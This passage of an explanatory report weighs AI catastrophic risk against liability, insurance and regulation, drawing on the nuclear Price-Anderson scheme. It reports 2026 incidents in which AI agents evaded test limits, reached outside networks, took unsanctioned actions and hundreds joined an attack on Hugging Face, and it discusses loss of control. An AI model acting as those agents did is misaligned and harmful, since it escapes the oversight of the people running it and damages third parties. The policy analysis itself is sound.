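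Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. Monitoring alone is not enough, however, because staff must act on an alert before the agents find another way out. OpenAI's monitoring did produce alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but staff let the test continue after the first and resumed testing two days after the second. The agents found a new way out the next day.

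The other reading is that past rates say little about how bad the next failure could be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents. That search missed a fourth, so Anthropic searched 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a far higher figure for Mythos 5 in AISI's test:

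| What investigators counted | Count | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in Anthropic's wide search | 4 in 481 million records | 1 in 120 million |
| Incidents in Anthropic's first search | 3 in 141,000 records | 1 in 47,000 |
| Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Message-board agents that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 of 1,200 | 3 in 5 |

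These rates measure different things, and most of the 481 million records come from work where an agent had little chance of attacking anyone. They still show how much the risk depends on the model, the task and the agent's access. A company that ran 1,200 agents a week, applied the rate of 1 in 47,000 and treated its agents as independent would expect an incident about once every 39 weeks, normally involving one agent. In OpenAI's case, 700 agents took part in a single attack.

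The second reading fits the evidence better for agents that share a model, a goal and a way to communicate, since one agent's discovery can spread to the rest within hours. It is less certain for commercial agents. A million shopping agents work for different users on different tasks, so they have less reason to cooperate, and they normally run with safeguards on. But companies that run many agents on one project create much the same conditions as OpenAI's test. They would be safer if they limited the agents' combined access and stopped them at the first sign of unapproved communication.

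## Catastrophic harm and the limits of paying for losses

OpenAI could afford to investigate the July break-in, and Hugging Face could rebuild its servers. Some researchers fear that AI systems could also contribute to disasters that cost trillions of dollars or kill millions of people. Nuclear power is a useful precedent because the United States has had to decide since the 1950s who pays for an accident that could bankrupt the company responsible.

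### How the nuclear industry shares a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners responsible for all damages that courts award to the public after a nuclear accident. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts available for an accident at one reactor:

| Source of money | Maximum |
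|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool, with $158 million from each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent on the pool payments | about $0.8 billion |
| Most the industry can owe | about $16.3 billion |

Reactor owners would pay into the pool only after an accident. Each would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take almost seven years. If damages exceeded the $16.3 billion cap, Congress would decide whether to give victims more.

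According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site pays about $1.5 million a year for its $500 million of private insurance. The largest payout so far was about $71 million, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The industry has never had to use the pool.

The act works alongside direct safety regulation. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a reactor, and the NRC stations its own inspectors at operating plants. Since the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC has also required owners to carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, now at least $1.06 billion per site. Like a bank on the SWIFT network, an owner cannot skip the safety rules by offering to pay for accidents.

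The pool also gives owners a reason to watch one another, because each could owe about $166 million per reactor for another owner's accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the insurers' engineers inspect plants and how the owners' mutual insurer requires its members to join an industry safety institute. That institute once shared ignored warnings with a utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's two top executives were fired as a result.

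### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the act say the cap spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the rest.

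The value of this subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. Suppose an accident at one reactor could cause $90 billion of damage, of which the industry would pay $16.3 billion. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 100,000 per year, the remaining $73.7 billion has an expected cost of $737,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $7.4 million a year, about five times the average site's insurance premium.

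Supporters answer that the act gives victims a more certain source of money than an ordinary lawsuit would. Trout adds that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a high cap combined with compulsory insurance can make more money available than unlimited liability. The public does carry part of the industry's risk, but a bankrupt utility still could not pay another $70 billion if the cap were removed.

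### Why liability fails for a $10 trillion loss

A disaster could cost far more than any company owns. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund projected that the covid pandemic would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024.

Let *p* be the yearly probability of a disaster, *L* the loss and *K* the most the responsible company can pay. The expected cost to society is *p* · *L*, but the expected cost to the company is only

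*p* · min(*L*, *K*).

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. The company can pay at most 5 percent of the loss, so its own expected cost is $50 million a year.

A safeguard that halved the risk for $200 million a year would save society $500 million but the company only $25 million, so an owner who cared only about money would not buy it. If the possible loss doubled to $20 trillion, the company's expected cost would still be $50 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing even more harm.

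Competition can make this worse. Trout argues that the AI developers that most underestimate the risks are likely to be the most successful. If five companies face the same 1-in-10,000 risk and one believes it is 1 in a million, that company will probably spend the least on precautions and release its model first.

Deaths create a different problem because no payment can compensate the person who died. American regulators often value a safety measure at around $10 million or more for each death it is expected to prevent. At $10 million each, a million deaths would count as a $10 trillion loss. These figures help a regulator decide whether to require a guardrail, but they reflect what people will pay to reduce a small risk to themselves, not what would make up for a death.

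### When past losses mislead

A shop can learn its fraud rate from a few hundred thefts because no single theft is much larger than the rest. Some risks have heavy-tailed losses, where very large events are rare but account for much of the expected loss.

Suppose, for example, that AI incidents cost between $1 million and $10 trillion, and that incidents above any given size become five times rarer each time that size increases tenfold:

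| Cost of incident | Share of incidents | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 80% | 0.8% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 16% | 1.6% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.64% | 6.3% |
| More than $10 billion | 0.16% | 88% |

An insurer that had seen 200 such incidents would have a 73 percent chance of having seen none above $10 billion. In that case, the average loss in its records would typically be about an eighth of the true average.

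Nobody knows whether AI losses follow this pattern. A long record of small losses cannot by itself rule out a $10 trillion loss, because the record would look much the same whether or not such a loss was possible.

### Help with a pandemic weapon

An AI model could help somebody make and release a dangerous virus by explaining methods or correcting laboratory mistakes. The published evidence on how much models help is mixed. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested models on practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly, while expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

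Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. These results show that models have relevant knowledge, but answering questions is easier than growing a virus. The results also come from models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the RAND result offers little reassurance now.

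A pandemic does not meet the condition that losses per event are limited, because a virus spreads far beyond its first victims. It also fails the condition that money can repair the harm. Even a very low rate of successful misuse could therefore be too high.

### Simultaneous attacks on infrastructure

AI agents could help attackers break into many power companies, hospitals or banks at once. Losses can spread through shared software. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and damaged companies around the world. The White House estimated the cost at more than $10 billion.

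Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents in July 2026 showed that many agents can quickly adopt one agent's method. Neither case involved a long power or water outage, so they are better evidence of attackers' abilities and speed than of how much damage is possible.

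This risk mainly violates the condition that events are roughly independent. If a storm cuts power in one region, other regions can send repair crews and spare equipment. Those regions have much less to spare if an attack disables their grids on the same day. Some of the damage could be repaired, but patients who died during a hospital power failure could not be brought back.

### Loss of control over AI systems

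Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend and people can no longer stop them. Most of the evidence for this risk comes from tests and smaller incidents. In the July incidents at OpenAI and AISI, agents evaded limits and built on one another's work without permission, but staff could still stop them.

Agents would have to take a much larger step to copy themselves beyond anyone's reach or keep control of computers that people want to shut down. The size of that step for future models is uncertain, and the tests cannot determine it.

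If a company lost control of its AI agents, the condition that defenders learn as fast as attackers would no longer hold. Visa can correct its rules after a month of high fraud, but a company that could no longer stop its agents might not get a chance to correct its mistake. There would also be nobody able both to prevent further harm and to pay for it. A promise to compensate people for a disaster that threatened human survival would be worthless.

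### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. Courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation when an AI system caused a smaller harm linked to such a risk.

In the $10 trillion example, ordinary liability leaves $950 million of expected cost a year that the company does not bear. Suppose a related near miss has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year. A court could make the company bear this cost by charging it $95 billion for each near miss, because 1 percent of $95 billion is $950 million. The company could pay that amount, and the risk of having to pay it would be a good reason to buy the $200 million safeguard.

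If the yearly chance of a near miss were only 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to be $950 billion, more than the company is worth. Writing for LawAI, a law and AI institute, Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near misses first.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives several other objections. Courts would have to guess how closely a small harm was related to a disaster, and companies might decide that spending on good lawyers is safer than spending on better safeguards. The awards could also be large enough to violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $10 million of harm, an award of $95 billion would be 9,500 times the compensation.

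Weil's proposal still has the important advantage of giving companies a reason to take small failures seriously. But a court would have to decide how much an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in reveals about the chance of losing control, and experts disagree widely about that.

### A government insurer with a price for risk

Trout instead proposes a compulsory government insurance programme for developers of the most powerful models. Each developer would pay a fee for every large training run, based on the run's estimated risk. If a run created a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be about $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the fee by $500 million, so the developer would gain by spending $200 million on it.

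Nuclear fees were never a good incentive for safety. Under the old federal scheme, the government based them on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not reduce them by running the plant more safely.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each developer has a reason to understate its own risk, so the government could exclude a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Some of the fees would fund safety research.

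Honest experts can still be wrong. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and they agree on 1 in 100,000, the fee will be one hundredth of what it should be, and nobody will be able to detect the mistake from claims data. Trout also accepts that governments could not pay for an extinction. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax that makes dangerous training more expensive.

For disasters that private insurers could partly cover, Trout would hold developers liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and make insurance compulsory. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would discourage AI development without making developers much more careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly proposes that private insurers cover the first losses and the government cover the excess, subject to conditions such as security rules.

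In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Such an insurer could inspect developers without fear of losing them to a more lenient rival. This arrangement might improve precautions, but the government would still need the power to stop a project if the insurer and the developers both underestimated a risk. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

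### Numerical limits

Regulators can also decide which risks nobody may impose, whatever they offer to pay. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. It considers risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

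A limit on each person's risk of death is not enough when one event could kill many people. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that killed everybody in Britain would put each resident exactly at the individual limit. The British regulator therefore adds a separate test for major industrial sites, which treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

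If the permitted frequency of an accident fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for one that killed 10 million people would be 1 in a billion per year. This calculation is not part of the British rules, but it shows how strict a limit for AI disasters might be.

No company could confirm such a low risk by waiting. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below even 1 in a million a year would take about 3 million years without a disaster. Engineers instead estimate how likely each part of a reactor is to fail, then combine the estimates. AI developers would find this method harder to defend because their safeguards may not fail independently, as with Claude Code's two filters.

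The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is less precise. Developers that sign it must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, usually by defining levels of dangerous capability. They must add a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The risks they must consider include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

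The weakness is that developers largely write their own criteria. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request changes, so it can challenge a poor decision. However, no common numerical threshold defines when the risk is too high.

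Europe also has no liability law specific to AI. The Commission withdrew its proposed directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for one after the year's incidents with AI agents.

### Three American bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed giving the government power over the most advanced models before they cause harm. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals:

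| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill that Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
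| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a July bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three proposals is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among that act's original cosponsors, but its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

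The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies, which could help a victim such as Hugging Face. Developers still couldn't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so the power to block a model matters more for the largest risks. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and how much research those models do without human oversight.

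According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the proposal also includes civil penalties and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply to developers until July 2028.

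### The case for resilience and ordinary regulation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against treating AI as an exceptional danger in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations take years to adopt new technology for important work. They recommend making society more resilient, meaning better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

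Resilience has clear advantages against attacks on infrastructure, because backup systems and faster software repairs work whether the attacker uses an American model, a freely downloadable one or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If everyone depended on one approved model, a flaw in it could cause correlated losses throughout the economy.

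Their argument is weaker for a pandemic, because a virus could kill many people before a vaccine was ready. They expect familiar measures, such as monitoring and limited access, to work against loss of control. The July incidents only partly support this expectation, because OpenAI had alerts and still failed to contain its agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), is that there is no good set of past cases or accepted theory from which to calculate the chance that AI will destroy humanity. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any guess at that chance can seem decisive. If somebody values human extinction at $1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million yearly chance would justify spending up to $1 billion a year to remove it, while a one-in-a-billion chance would justify only $1 million, and no available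 evidence shows which guess is more accurate.

The same reasoning could also defeat a proposed restriction, because somebody could guess that the restriction had a one-in-a-million chance of delaying a technology that would save humanity. This is a good reason not to ban a model just because a disaster is imaginable. It is a weaker objection to rules based on things people can test, such as whether a model helps novices make a virus or escapes from a closed network. Not all the relevant probabilities are tiny by the standards of safety regulation, either. British officials treat a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths as the limit of what is tolerable.

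### One model, two kinds of risk

The same model could buy a laptop for one user and give another dangerous advice about viruses. A company can learn almost nothing about the risk of such advice from a million correct purchases, so it should not use a low refund rate as evidence that the model is safe to release.

Governments can still apply different rules to catastrophic harm and everyday losses. A regulator could test the model for catastrophic risks before release, while card networks and courts decide afterwards who pays for wrong purchases. American insurance already has a similar division. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which the Price-Anderson system covers separately. A separate fund for AI disasters could also keep one enormous claim from using up the money for everyday refunds.

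The boundary would be harder to draw for AI. A release of radiation is fairly easy to identify, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) anticipates disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. If a hijacked agent shut down a hospital's computers, one insurer might call it an ordinary cyberattack and another an AI incident.

Safeguards for one use can also interfere with another. For example, filters stopped commercial models from analysing Hugging Face's attack records. Giving vetted users wider access could reduce this problem, but it would make stolen credentials more valuable.

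The same change to a model can affect both the risk of wrong purchases and the risk of catastrophic harm. For example, training an agent to persist with difficult purchases might also make it better at getting around security barriers. A developer could tolerate a small rise in wrong purchases while it worked on a fix, but it would need to repeat the tests for catastrophic risks before releasing the new version, even if the agent had improved on every shopping measure.
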